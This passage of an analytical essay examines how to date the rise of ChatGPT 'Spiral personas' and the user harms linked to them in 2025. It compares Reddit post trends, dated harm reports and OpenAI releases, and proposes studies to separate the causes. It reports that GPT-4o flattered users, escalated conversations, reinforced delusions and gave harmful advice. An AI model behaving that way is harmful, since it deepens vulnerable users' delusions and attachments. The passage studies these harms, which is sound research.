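The October 2024 alert concerned therapy, which has little to do with personas. Among posts about therapy but not companionship, 0.8% also discussed AI sentience, compared with 1.8% of all posts and 6.2% of those about companionship but not therapy. The topics closer to Spiral personas grew later. An alert comes after the growth it detects, so the 5 March alert for spiritual posts suggests that they were already increasing before the 27 March update. It could be a false alarm, and the update could still have sped up the growth. But the alert fits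 the trickle that Lopez saw in early 2025 better than a sudden start at the end of March.

### Why the two datings can both be right

Dai and colleagues and Lopez counted different things. Someone can rely on ChatGPT for comfort for a year without it ever taking a name, and most people who do will never post a manifesto. From May 2024, GPT-4o may have gradually increased the number of users closely attached to ChatGPT, and a later change may have turned some of those attachments into Spiral personas.

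The r/ChatGPT study couldn't have confirmed or ruled out the 27 March release, the one Lopez most suspects, because the only 2025 releases among its twelve dates are those of 31 January, 16 April and 7 August. If a trend had turned upward on 27 March, the study's statistical model would have had to place the change in January or mid-April, or miss it. The fitted slope for poetic language became four times as steep before the April peak, but the model can't show whether this happened in January or March.

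Averaging over 30 days blurs the dates further, and there may be too few posts to distinguish between causes two weeks apart. The forum averages 125 posts a day, or 1,750 in two weeks. If the share about AI sentience rose from 2.0% to 2.8%, the count would rise from 35 to 49, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The peak in April is also hard to interpret. Four of the five features in the table above reached their highest share that month, whereas Lopez thought that comments written entirely by chatbots peaked in June and July. Persona users may have left r/ChatGPT for their own subreddits after April. Moderators may also have started removing more of their posts, and the study excludes removed posts.

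### Dated reports from the Human Line Project

Morrin and colleagues' 185 reports of harm linked to chatbots are the only published set of cases with onset dates from the people affected or someone who knew them. Of these, 86 include the month and year of onset, 33 reported by the affected person and 53 by someone else. Most of the dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues mention the flattering update and the new memory feature, both from April, but warn that the pattern may simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

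The group collected its reports from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026, and this timing could produce the same pattern. Suppose equal numbers of people came to harm every month and each reported it exactly four months later. The reports would then describe harm that began between 7 April and 2 October 2025, almost exactly the two quarters in which the real dates are concentrated, even though nothing had changed in April. Real delays vary, so the dates would be less sharply bounded. Someone harmed in early 2024 may never have heard of the group, and someone harmed in December 2025 may not yet have recognised the problem.

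The form's wording adds uncertainty. People reporting on someone else's behalf answered the question "When did this happen?", which didn't specify whether "this" meant the first strange belief, the breakdown of a marriage or a stay in hospital. These events could be months apart. Many of the 86 dates may also be unrelated to a persona, since the raters found a clear belief in AI consciousness in only 47 of the 102 reports with definite delusions.

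Comparing ChatGPT with other chatbots in the same data would help explain the timing. ChatGPT was involved in 126 of the 185 reports, and the others mostly concerned Character.AI, Gemini, Claude and Grok, or didn't identify a chatbot. If harms from the other chatbots are also concentrated between April and September, the collection period or general publicity probably explains the pattern. If only the ChatGPT cases are concentrated in those months, that would point to something OpenAI did. There may be too few dated reports about other chatbots to tell, but Morrin and colleagues have the data to check.

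### The cooling in August

Lopez noticed a clear cooling from August 2025, as users returned to their previous interests and wrote more of their own comments. She thought the likely reason was OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August. This is plausible given how GPT-4o differed from its replacement, GPT-5. In tests through ChatGPT's ordinary chat window, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found about three times as much flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. The tests used temporary chats, which kept one conversation from influencing the next, so they didn't measure the effect of memory. They also probably used the GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in August, which many users suspected was weaker than the original.

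But a surge in April could have led to a decline in August whatever OpenAI did. Morrin and colleagues found that symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration. If Spiral personas keep people's attention for about as long, half of those who started in April would have stopped by August. The commenter who described a months-long episode under Lopez's essay said it lasted from April to about late June, when GPT-4o was still available.

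The withdrawal also changed what people posted about. In the week after GPT-5's release, r/ChatGPT received about 700 posts a day, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. Dai and colleagues identified 1,332 complaints about the change, and at least 406 of them involved emotional support or attachment. An August post grieving a lost persona is evidence that the persona existed, but the persona could have begun in April. A count of all persona posts might therefore rise in a week when few new personas began.

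### Tests that could separate the causes

A better study would start from onset dates. Many users describe the awakening in their introductions, and some give the day. Exported chat histories are more reliable because they include dates, whereas users may misremember the awakening as closer to an update they later read about. If a researcher interviews users, it would be best not to mention any release until they have said when the persona appeared.

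The two weeks from 27 March to 9 April would be the most informative. Suppose volunteers supply 60 dated chat histories, and five personas began in the two weeks before 27 March, 22 in the next two weeks, and 24 in the two weeks after that. Memory of past chats couldn't explain the rise from 5 to 22 unless OpenAI had already given it to some users. If the numbers were 5, 6 and 24 instead, memory would be the more likely cause. Dates given only as "early April" would be too imprecise to tell these patterns apart, so the researcher should publish how many users gave an exact day.

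Users of other chatbots can serve as a control group. If new personas on ChatGPT rose from 10 a month to 60 while those on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek together rose from 4 to 8, general publicity could explain a doubling on ChatGPT, but the remaining threefold increase would need another explanation. Researchers would have to count each persona under the model where it began, because users often move personas between companies. Lopez found very few cases that hadn't involved ChatGPT, so a control group drawn from her sample would be too small. A larger study would have to search for such cases deliberately.

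Persona posts should be reported both as totals and as shares of all posts in the forum, because each can mislead. Totals rise when a forum gains users, and shares can fall because people are posting more about something else. If persona posts on r/ChatGPT went from 4 a day to 10 during the week of GPT-5's release, their share would have fallen from 3.2% (4 of 125 posts) to 1.4% (10 of 700). Someone looking only at the share would have concluded that personas were declining, although posts about them had more than doubled.

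The way OpenAI released memory may offer the best test of whether memory caused the rise in cases. If paying subscribers could use past chats weeks before free users, or people in one country before those in another, each group should show its own rise shortly after it gained the feature. The 27 March update would instead have affected all GPT-4o users at about the same time. The researcher would need to get the exact release dates for each country and plan from OpenAI, and to ask users which plan they were on, since posts seldom mention it. Paying users probably talk to ChatGPT more, so the researcher should compare the change in each group rather than the number of cases. Free users also got a lighter version of memory, which might produce a smaller rise.

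OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, brought it back and then retired it, which provides another test. If GPT-4o was producing the personas, new onsets should have fallen after 7 August 2025, recovered at least partly when the model returned, and fallen again after February 2026. The evidence so far is mostly about posts rather than onsets. TechRepublic reported a sharp fall in posts after the retirement, but established users who gave up or moved to private servers could have caused that even if new personas were appearing as often as before. Lopez found some new cases that seemed to have started after 7 August, so the withdrawal didn't stop them entirely.

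Researchers could also rerun Dai and colleagues' model with the missing dates added, then allow bends on any day. If the best date for the rise in posts about sentience and spirituality were 12 March, no release in the timeline would explain it well. They should also test dates on which OpenAI released nothing. If 3 March or 20 April fits as well as 27 March, the match with the update is very little evidence that the update caused the rise.
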